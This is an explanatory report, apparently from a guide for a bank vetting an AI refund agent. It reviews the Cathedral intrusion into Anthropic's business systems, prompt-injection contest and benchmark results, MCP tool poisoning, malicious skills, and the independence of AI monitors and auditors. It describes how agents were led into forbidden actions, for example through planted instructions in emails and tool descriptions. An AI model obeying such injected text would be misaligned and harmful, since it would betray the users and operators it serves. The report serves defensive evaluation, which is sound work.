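In October 2026, a test of Anthropic's systems led to a public argument about what the testers had found and whether they had followed the rules. Cathedral, a months-old security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for a way in. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the agents entered through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT, and reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

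Cathedral considers this a warning to American companies. Its draft report, which The Washington Post reviewed, describes a serious gap between new attack capabilities and the defences around the country's most sensitive technology. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of business systems but accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security. It said they never reached source code, model weights (its models' trained parameters) or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day.

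The two companies also give different impressions of how hard the intrusion was. Cathedral emphasises that its agents needed less than 12 hours. Anthropic replies that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Both could be true if the 12 hours leave out the failed attempts. A report that gave only the 12 hours would omit this failure, which is useful evidence for a security department about Anthropic's own software.

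Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem, that third-party applications are a risk for everyone, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. This account comes from 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article. The summary also reports that the exposed systems held some business contacts and basic user account records.

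Stamos's view is probably the best guide to severity, since both companies have something to gain. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, so an alarming result is good advertising, while Anthropic has customers to reassure. The incident is much less serious than it might have been because the haul did not include model weights. But salaries and internal discussions of Anthropic's advanced models would be valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service, and nobody outside the two companies knows how far a less restrained attacker could have gone.

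Anthropic says Cathedral didn't disclose all its activity or fully comply with its bug-bounty programme, which lets outsiders look for flaws and earn rewards for reporting them. Cathedral says it kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice for security research.

That defence doesn't fully address the rules as Anthropic published them in May 2026. Under those rules, researchers must go no further than is minimally required to prove that a flaw exists. They must also avoid accessing communications or stored data, except inadvertently, and must not keep any. Meeting transcripts and Slack messages are communications. If Cathedral's agents read a few messages to prove that they could, Anthropic may reasonably call that a breach even if Cathedral reasonably considers it minimal. An outsider can't tell who is right without a full record of what the agents opened.

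Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw to third parties until it gives written permission. Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic earlier in October and notified the affected suppliers, and the Post later reviewed the draft report. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic had given permission by then.

The most difficult issue is whether Anthropic could authorise the test. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excluded systems that third parties own or operate, including those of its service providers. Under the bug-bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its sole judgment, act in good faith, but it can't make that promise on behalf of a company that supplies its HR software. Cathedral may have had separate permission from the suppliers, but neither side has said so.

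This is a reason to settle permissions before testing the refund agent. If the scope covers only the vendor's own software, the testers may have to stop at the connection to the payment company, which is where a real attacker might get in. If they continue without the payment company's consent, the vendor could face a legal dispute. The vendor could get consent by writing a right to test into its contracts with suppliers. A large cloud host probably won't negotiate special terms, but a smaller payment company might.

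The scope must also apply to the testers' own software. An AI agent looking for a way in may treat a supplier's system as another route, and a written instruction to stay away is a weak safeguard. The vendor can restrict the test environment's network connections to an approved list so that a tester's agent can't reach excluded systems. The vendor can also keep its own record of the testers' traffic and compare it with their report, which would help settle a dispute like the one over what Cathedral disclosed.

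## What large attack trials show about testing agents

Most red-team reports stay private, so the bank has little to compare its vendor's report with. The main exception is public contests, in which hundreds of people attack the same agents under the same rules and the organisers publish the counts.

### The Gray Swan contest

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI red teaming, hosted what was then the largest such contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it alongside AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

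Each scenario gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules. In one, a medical clerk could look up the records of 100 patients but was allowed to open only the current user's, and participants tried to obtain someone else's. Some attacks were direct, with the participant talking to the agent, and others were indirect, like the email with white text.

Some scenarios used a program to check whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, some used a vote by three language models that read the whole conversation, and some used both. Participants who disagreed with a rejection could appeal to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK institute.

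The judges sometimes made mistakes in the participants' favour. One agent was told not to write French, and a participant won by getting it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. In another case, the goal was to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, but a participant got credit after convincing it that the vials were ten times as concentrated. Zou and colleagues found these cases by checking a subset by hand and don't estimate how common they were. Since participants had no reason to appeal a win, the figure of 62,000 is probably somewhat too high.

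About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but Zou and colleagues report an overall rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, which presumably often contained several attempts. By this measure, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%. Indirect attacks meant to make an agent take a forbidden action, the main danger for the refund agent, succeeded 36.8% of the time.

### Transfer between models

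Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most did so in nearly every scenario with ten. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest, so participants hadn't written any of the attacks for them.

Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One attack template, with only the harmful request changed for each scenario, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Blocking anyone who sends several suspicious emails would therefore help the refund agent's vendor less against an attacker who had perfected the email on another company's model.

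Larger models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust, and o3-mini and o4-mini differed substantially in robustness despite similar capabilities. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. More capable models did somewhat better on average, so a vendor that upgrades its model may get a safer agent, but the bank shouldn't assume so without testing it.

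Gray Swan ran a second contest limited to indirect attacks, in which the agent's final reply also generally had to look innocent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but model size is a poor basis for choosing.

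The organisers took a sample of the successful attacks and retried them on other models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A red-teaming firm that develops its attacks on a cheap, weak model may therefore learn little about an agent built on a robust one.

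Skill also seems to have been concentrated in a few people. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. In four of the families, a single participant wrote every example. The vendor should therefore ask who will work on its engagement, since a firm's best-known attacker may be assigned to other work.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

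An earlier US government experiment measured how much a result can depend on the testers' effort. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 publication from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free set of tests from ETH Zurich in which an agent working on a legitimate task comes across planted instructions.

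The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK institute then wrote new attacks for this particular model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the workplace tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, so they did not depend on quirks of the original tasks.

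Both measurements used the same model. A vendor could have honestly reported 11% and still left a buyer badly mistaken about the risk from a determined attacker.

The 11% came from fixed testing, in which every system faces the same prepared attacks. In adaptive testing, which produced the 81%, people study how a system responds and tailor attacks to it. A fixed suite makes it easy to repeat tests and compare two versions of an agent. Adaptive testing is closer to what a real attacker does, but its results depend on the testers' skill and time, so two vendors' scores may not be comparable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests partly because current models increasingly resist the attacks in fixed suites.

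CAISI also measured the effect of repeating an attack. It tried the attack 25 times on each of five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful program or sending out a login code. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average was lower because the tasks differed, and some attacks rarely or never worked however often CAISI repeated them.

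Results for Claude Opus 4.5 follow the same pattern. On a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. A tester therefore has to measure the risk from a persistent attacker, because it can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate.

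### Results in 2026

Developers now publish some of these measurements themselves, though not in a common format. VentureBeat compared four developers in late spring. Anthropic reported attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta relied on the AgentDojo benchmark.

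How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the type of agent. In February, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. A vendor that quotes only the coding result for an agent that clicks through websites therefore understates the risk.

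Scores on prompt injection tests improved during the year. Claude Opus 5, released in July, had a 0% attack success rate as a browser agent across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a Gray Swan benchmark, its attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported the company's best result yet on an external injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reported that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

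OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' emails, and it implies that nearly 3% of those attacks succeeded in OpenAI's test.

Anthropic's low scores may partly reflect familiarity with the attacks. After the second contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks that had beaten that developer's models. This is a sensible way to get weaknesses fixed, but if a developer trains a model on those attacks, the model's later score on similar ones will be weaker evidence of how it would handle new kinds of attack.

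Other testers' own attacks have succeeded more often. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds attacks modelled on real incidents to office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5, and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. PromptArmor sells assessments of AI vendors' risk, so it has a commercial interest in finding vulnerable agents. The margins of error are too wide to separate the two Gemini models, but they can't explain the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.5. Google ranked first here, but its Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in Gray Swan's second contest, which is a reason to distrust old rankings.

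Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto Mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. For those 720 runs, the calculation applied earlier to ElevenLabs would put the failure rate below about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those tested. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

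Four recent results for Opus 5 and software running on it therefore range from zero to a large majority:

| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser tests, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | 10.0% |
| Rehberger's targeted attack on Claude Code | About 60–80% |

All four could be accurate. The best models now resist most attacks in published benchmarks, which is progress since the first contest, but a skilled person with a particular target can still find an attack that works.

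### What to ask of a testing service

Running a fixed suite of attacks on the refund agent measures its resistance to known attacks. This test is still worth buying, but the service's report should also state how many attacks the testers wrote for this agent after seeing its responses, and how long they spent. If the agent has an AIUC-1 certificate, the bank could ask whether AIUC's assessors revised their attacks when the agent resisted the first version.

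The report should give success rates for several numbers of attempts, because the right number depends on the attacker's situation. Anyone can email the refund agent at no cost, so the vendor should want to know what happens after 100 attempts or more. Ten might be enough for an agent that only employees can reach, if a failed attack alerts the security team. Without these rates, the bank might prefer a vendor that reports 1% after one attempt to one that reports 2% after 15, although the second agent may well be safer.

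A passing result can also become outdated even if the vendor changes nothing, because a new type of attack published in March may invalidate a test from January. The test report should therefore give the date of the attack collection as well as the date of the test, and the contract should require retests at fixed intervals. Gray Swan aims to update its second benchmark quarterly, which seems a reasonable interval for retesting an agent that spends money.

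### Contest agents and deployed agents

Contest results can exaggerate the danger to a deployed agent. In Gray Swan's second contest, participants saw the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked for developers' filters to be turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message. A stranger who writes to the refund agent doesn't know its instructions or the names of its tools.

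The contest also limited attackers in one way. They couldn't adjust their approach after the agent replied, whereas a real customer can correspond with an agent for weeks. Rehberger attacked an actual product with its safety check switched on, so these findings can't all be dismissed as artificial.

A better reason for optimism is that a successful injection may not cause a loss. The judges in these contests could count a forbidden tool call as a success, but the refund agent's payment system might refuse it. Filters also help somewhat. In the tests of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards reduced an attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

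Fixed rules outside the model can protect an agent better than switching to a more resistant model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent so that indirect injections can't take effect. The refund agent's vendor could use a simpler rule and pay refunds only after the warehouse has scanned the returned goods. An attacker couldn't get past that rule by sending more emails. If the vendor instead switched from a model that fell for 2% of attacks to one that fell for 0.2%, an attacker could make up the difference by sending ten times as many emails.

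Limits like this are less useful against leaks, because the agent has to read customers' details to do its job, and nobody can take back a home address once the agent has sent it to a stranger. The vendor can reduce the damage by giving the agent access only to the orders of the customer who wrote in.

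## Scans of MCP servers: examining what agents connect to

Restricting the refund agent to one customer's orders works only if software enforces the restriction. The MCP server in front of the order database is the natural place to do this, because every lookup passes through it. Testers who only email the agent learn little about this server or the payment server, so security firms, researchers and online registries have started to examine the servers themselves.

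### How an agent uses an MCP server

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides a session into discovery, selection and invocation. During discovery, the client software connects to the payment server and fetches a list of its tools, each with a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. During selection, the model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool. During invocation, the model fills in the inputs, such as an order number and an amount, and the client sends the call. The server carries it out and returns a result for the model to read.

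The vendor has to trust something at each step. When it connects, it trusts that the server belongs to the payment company and runs the reviewed code. During discovery, the model takes in the tool descriptions as trusted context, which *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains. During selection, the model may copy an order number from a stranger's email, and the server has to decide whether to accept it. The result that the server returns is also outside text. MCP standardises the format of a call, but Sun and colleagues note that it doesn't enforce limits on privileges or check that a tool's behaviour matches its description.

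A server's credentials can also allow more than the agent is supposed to do. The client typically identifies itself with an access token, and the server uses its own key to reach the payment company. If that key can refund any sum and the vendor enforces the €100 cap only in the agent's software, anyone who can call the server directly can ignore the cap. The cap should be enforced in the server or, preferably, in the payment company's settings for the key.

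*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard in which the client asks the user's permission before it calls a tool. This suits an assistant on someone's laptop, but the refund agent runs overnight with no user present, so the safeguard is lost unless the vendor builds an approval queue.

### What a review covers

A review of the payment server would cover roughly the following:

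| Item | What the reviewer checks | A problem this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and version | Who publishes the server, and which release is running | The vendor installed a stranger's server with a similar name |
| Permissions | Which orders, sums and files the server's account can reach | The order server can edit records it only needs to read |
| Authentication | Whether the server refuses callers without a valid token | Anyone on the internet can request a refund |
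| Tool descriptions | The full text the model receives, compared with the code | A description contains an instruction to the agent |
| Changes after approval | Whether code, descriptions and permissions match the approved ones | A harmless tool has gained the power to delete |
| Dependencies | Which outside packages the server installs | An attacker controls one of the packages |
| Logging | Whether the records link each call to a caller and a payment | Nobody can trace a wrong refund |

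Checking a server's origin takes some care. Hasan and colleagues found at least two servers for the payment company Stripe on a single registry, one under Stripe's name and the other apparently published by an individual.

Changes made to a server after approval are the hardest to control. The vendor can freeze the version of a server it runs itself, but the operator of a remote server can replace the code at any time. The vendor can store a fingerprint of the approved descriptions and stop the agent when they change, but AIUC-1 makes such monitoring optional, and it wouldn't reveal new code behind an unchanged description. To detect that code, the vendor needs a contractual right to be notified of changes and needs to compare calls with payments regularly.

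### How many servers have flaws

Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 and kept the 583 with at least ten GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. SonarQube, a tool that checks code against fixed rules, found ordinary vulnerabilities in 42 of these, or 7.2%. In half of the 42, the code exposed credentials such as keys to paid AI services.

SonarQube found nothing in the 61 servers that companies maintain for their own products. That is a reason to prefer official servers, although with a sample of 61, the true share of such servers with findings could still be about 5%.

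The best-known figure in the study is that 5.5% of servers showed tool poisoning, meaning instructions planted in a tool's description to manipulate the model. Hasan and colleagues tested for this in a random sample of only 83 servers, because the specialised scanner they used, mcp-scan, needed each server installed and configured. The scan worked on 73, so 5.5% represents four servers, which they describe as cases of "potential" poisoning. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 13%. The abstract gives the percentage soon after the figure of 1,899 servers, so a reader could easily infer that about 100 were poisoned. Hasan and colleagues kept the same percentages in an April 2026 revision.

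Later studies are larger. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories for three types of flaw and counted a flaw only if they could produce a working attack on it through an agent. They found 106 such flaws, 67 of which have received identifiers in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. Padilla tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities.

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser scanned more than 19,000 repositories for the security company Trend Micro. Their AI agent flagged 17,558 possible flaws, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. Another model reviewed a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438, of which human reviewers confirmed 93, or 4.1% of the sample. Oliveira and Fiser estimated a total of about 770 flaws by multiplying 4.1% by the number of repositories. But the 4.1% is a share of flagged flaws, so they should have multiplied it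 by 15,000, which gives about 610 flaws in at most about 3% of repositories. The true number could be higher, since nobody checked the 1,849 candidates that the last model rejected.

| Study | What counted | Result | Per 100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One of three flaw types, with a working attack | 106 flaws | 0.3 |
| Oliveira and Fiser, recalculated | AI-flagged flaw that a person judged exploitable | About 610 flaws | 3 |
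| Hasan and colleagues | Breach of a SonarQube security rule | 42 servers | 7 |
| Padilla | Reportable flaw in a live server | 68 flaws | 16 |

Most of this spread probably comes from differences in what was counted and which servers were scanned, so a vendor that quotes the lowest figure isn't necessarily describing a safer product. The average matters less to the bank than the security of the two servers the refund agent uses.

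Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access. Some may use another kind of login, and a server that returns only public information may not need one. Of the servers confirmed in one round, 41.6% were unreachable three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign of hasty deployment without security review. Some may only have been offline temporarily, but even a temporary outage is a problem for a payment agent that depends on the server.

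### False alarms and missed flaws

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, published the most useful comparison of scanners in November. They ran their own scanner, SCAN-MCP, on 10,121 servers collected between April and July 2025, and it produced 27,123 reports. They then ran it and several alternatives on a sample of 100 servers and tried to reproduce every reported flaw in an isolated environment:

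| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which applies fixed rules to code | 141 | 27 | 81% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 63% |
| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| A language model given the raw code | 126 | 64 | 49% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 17% |

An unconfirmed report could still describe a real flaw, because Zha and colleagues couldn't test some flaws without a login or a storage service. They also designed the scanner that came first. Even so, Semgrep's result means an engineer would investigate about five reports to find one real flaw.

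The filters that made Zha and colleagues' scanner more precise also made it miss real flaws. Without them, it found 44 more, along with hundreds of unconfirmed reports, so the filtered version had missed at least a quarter of what the method could find. Tencent's scanner also found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, which is a good reason to run more than one scanner. Sun and colleagues measured misses directly for two older scanners, which overlooked 64% and 73% of the flaws in their test.

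A language model's judgement seems much worse in Oliveira and Fiser's sweep, where only 4% of the sampled reports survived review, but they were stricter about which findings mattered. More than half of the 438 reports that reached human review ignored context, for instance by warning that an attacker could change a database that the server already let users change. Both teams used models from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

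Some flaws arise only when tools are used together. Suppose one of the refund agent's tools saves order records to a shared folder and another emails files from that folder to customers. Each tool works as intended, but together they could send one customer's address to another customer. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 flaws of this kind in nine of the 100 servers. The harmful effect never appeared when they tried the last tool in each sequence alone. The scanners from Semgrep, Tencent and Cisco, which examined tools one at a time, reported none of the 19 flaws.

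Zha and colleagues looked only for combinations within a single server. The refund agent uses at least two servers, so a reviewer also has to consider combinations across them, even if separate scans of the order server and the payment server come back clean.

A scanner that reads descriptions also misses what the code and settings allow. While installing servers, Hasan and colleagues noticed one that required access to a Mac's entire disk to read the user's notes, and another that approved sensitive operations automatically. mcp-scan flagged neither server. A person filling in the permissions row of a review would easily notice both problems.

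### Marketplaces for agent skills

Agents can also gain abilities from skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that explain how to do a task. The refund agent's vendor might download one for reading photographed receipts. The marketplaces are huge: skills.sh listed more than 1.3 million skills in October 2026, according to Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*

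Buyers can't rely on other users to have checked a skill. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined 65,175 listings on ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. About 78% had neither a star nor a comment, and 85% of the listings with readable text contained signs of sensitive powers, such as running commands or using the network.

The skill registry ClawHub runs three scanners, which disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. Xiong and Zhang had two people judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst caught 22%. Depending on the scanner, the reviewers agreed with 51% to 75% of its flags. They also thought that about 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged needed attention. The reviewers flagged any clear concern, not only malice, and the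 sample came from a pool of 276 skills, so these rates may not hold across the registry. Even so, a clean result from all three scanners is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

Scanners can also disagree about the same line of a skill. Gao and colleagues describe a voice-message skill that exposes an access token when passing it to a script. Snyk's scanner rated this a high-severity problem and blocked the skill. NVIDIA's SkillSpector passed it with a medium-severity complaint about missing user warnings, and two other scanners passed it without mentioning the token. Across 386 skills, about 80% of reported risks appeared in only one scanner's report. Several green badges in a marketplace may therefore reflect quite different checks.

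Malicious skills seem to be rare, so a scanner's false alarms can far outnumber its real detections. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. On one labelled test set in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 6.5% of malicious skills and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones, while SkillFortify caught 55% and flagged 42%. At those rates, Cisco's scanner would catch about ten of the 157 and raise about 390 false alarms. SkillFortify would catch about 87 and raise more than 41,000 false alarms, far more than a small team could review.

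In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. A human reviewer should therefore start with the prerequisites listed in the receipt skill.

### Registries, code audits and OWASP's guidance

In late 2025, *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that registries of MCP servers lacked a vetted submission process. Skill marketplaces now do more, though a listing still mainly shows that somebody uploaded the package. ClawHub uses its scanners' results to help decide what to publish, and skills.sh displays reports from three security companies. Marketplaces also removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them.

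The vendor of a server that can move money should pay a security firm to audit the code. Ordinary security expertise helps a lot with this work. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 24 publicly recorded flaws in MCP software as of February, most of them familiar types, such as letting a user's input run as a command or reach files outside the permitted folder. The auditor also needs to understand how a model uses tool descriptions and combines tools, which conventional code reviews don't cover.

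The bank should ask for the audit report itself. Public advisories are a useful check on an auditor's skill. Padilla, for example, has published 19 and is withholding 49 others to give the servers' developers time to fix the flaws. A scanner company's count of "threats detected" is much less informative, because most of them may be false alarms.

OWASP has a separate list of ten risks for MCP, which Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10* describes as a working draft. One risk category on the list covers permissions that grow after approval. OWASP also released a guide for developers of MCP servers in February 2026. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, the guide recommends OAuth-based logins and isolated sessions, and prohibits "token passthrough", in which a server forwards a caller's token to another service. In the refund agent's case, the payment company could then be unable to tell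 whether the agent or the server had requested a refund. Both documents provide good criteria for a review, but the reviewer still needs to check the code to confirm a vendor's claim that it follows them.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company's investigation, the attack involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The preparation took months, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected with the affected engineers (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*).

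Some commentators saw the theft as the start of a new era. Sinkewicz (2026) quoted one such warning in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, before Binance had published its account. A cyber expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* said more specifically that Binance's own AI tools had become part of the hack. Fake interviews and tampered software are older than AI agents, so the use of the company's own AI tool seems to be the newest part of Binance's account.

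A review limited to the products a company sells would leave out tools that only its staff use. For example, the refund agent's vendor might have a certificate for the agent while its engineers use an uncertified AI assistant that can read the payment server's keys. Cathedral's agents similarly reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, not through Anthropic's own products.

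A scan might not have helped Binance. If the hackers used access that the AI tool was supposed to have, the attack could have worked without any flaw in the tool's code. A review of permissions would have been more likely to help, because it examines what an attacker could do with the tool after taking over an employee's account. Even then, hackers who had already compromised engineers might have found another route. The bank should still ask the refund agent's vendor to list every AI tool, including internal ones, that can reach the payment system or its credentials, and to state what each can do without a second person's approval.

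## A model of how independent an audit is

How much to trust the vendor's list of AI tools that can reach the payment system depends on who checked it. A list that the refund agent wrote about itself proves almost nothing. A list from an outside firm is better, but less so if the firm produced it with an AI agent that runs on the same model as the refund agent. Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander propose a way to grade such differences in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (September 2026).

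Agents already work as auditors. Gaetano (2026), in *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs*, reported that Cherry Hill sells external quality assessments, which are outside reviews of a company's internal audit department, done by a team of mostly AI agents. This raises a problem similar to one researchers face when they use one model to monitor another, where the monitor may have the same weaknesses as the model it watches.

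### Three grades, of which the lowest counts

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what the auditor shares with the audited agent, and who could have altered the evidence. For the refund agent, the grades would look like this:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
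| 0 | The agent or the team that runs it | The same model version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent, whose own account is the evidence |
| 1 | Another team at the vendor, under the same management | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | The vendor or its host, by editing ordinary logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the vendor pays | At most a cloud service | Whoever creates the records, but only before an outside witness has their fingerprint |
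| 3 | A firm that a regulator or insurer appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained model, and not the route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a vendor who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weak point. If a regulator sent an auditor who used the refund agent's own model to check the agent's summary of its work, the audit would get a 3 for control but a 0 overall. An AIUC-1 audit would get a 2 for control, because the vendor pays, but might get only a 1 for evidence, because tamper-evident logs are optional under that standard.

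If either side won't disclose which model and tools it uses, the grade for sharing can't exceed 1. Vendors will probably dislike this rule, but without it they could improve their grade by withholding this information.

An auditor can also be a fixed program with no AI in it. For the refund agent, this might be a script that compares every payment with the price of the order and the warehouse's record of the return. The script shares no model with the agent, but if it reads orders through the same connector, the connector's faults affect both. It could also repeat the agent's mistakes if its author and the vendor's engineers misread the refund policy in the same way.

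### Making records hard to alter

Suppose an engineer at the vendor wants to hide a €40 refund to a friend. If the auditor relies on the agent's monthly summary, the engineer only has to make the agent omit it. Ordinary logs would still show the refund, because the hosting software records every payment call whatever the agent writes. But an engineer with administrator access could delete that record.

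A score of 2 for evidence requires the software to sign each record and regularly compute a short fingerprint of the whole log, which an outside witness keeps. The engineer can still delete the line, but the remaining log will no longer match the fingerprint. The auditor can then detect the deletion, but may not be able to recover the line's contents.

The vendor could still invent records before sending the fingerprint. To earn a 3, it has to run the agent in a sealed part of a processor, whose hardware signs a statement of exactly which code is running. Engineers also call this statement an attestation, but it is unrelated to an accountant's report. Only the code it identifies holds the key for signing records. The attestation proves which code ran, but not that the agent made the right decision, so the agent could still refund a fraudster and record the refund correctly.

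### How shared components hide faults

Suppose the refund agent misses 10% of the suspicious claims it reads, and so does an AI auditor. If their misses are independent, 1% of the suspicious claims get past both. That share could be much higher if the agent and the auditor run on the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate it with a method that engineers use for backup equipment, such as two pumps that can fail together because they share a power line.

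Each shared component c has a chance γc of blinding both parties to a fault. The chance that at least one component does so is:

γ = 1 − ∏(1 − γc)

The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms for all shared components. If the shared model makes both parties miss 6% of faults and a shared connector makes them both miss 3.2%, then γ = 1 − 0.94 × 0.968, or about 0.09.

Each party also has misses of its own. If q is the chance of missing a fault that no shared component has hidden, each party's total miss rate is:

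p = γ + (1 − γ)q

With γ = 0.09 and q = 0.011, p is about 0.10, as assumed above. The chance that k such parties all miss a fault is:

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

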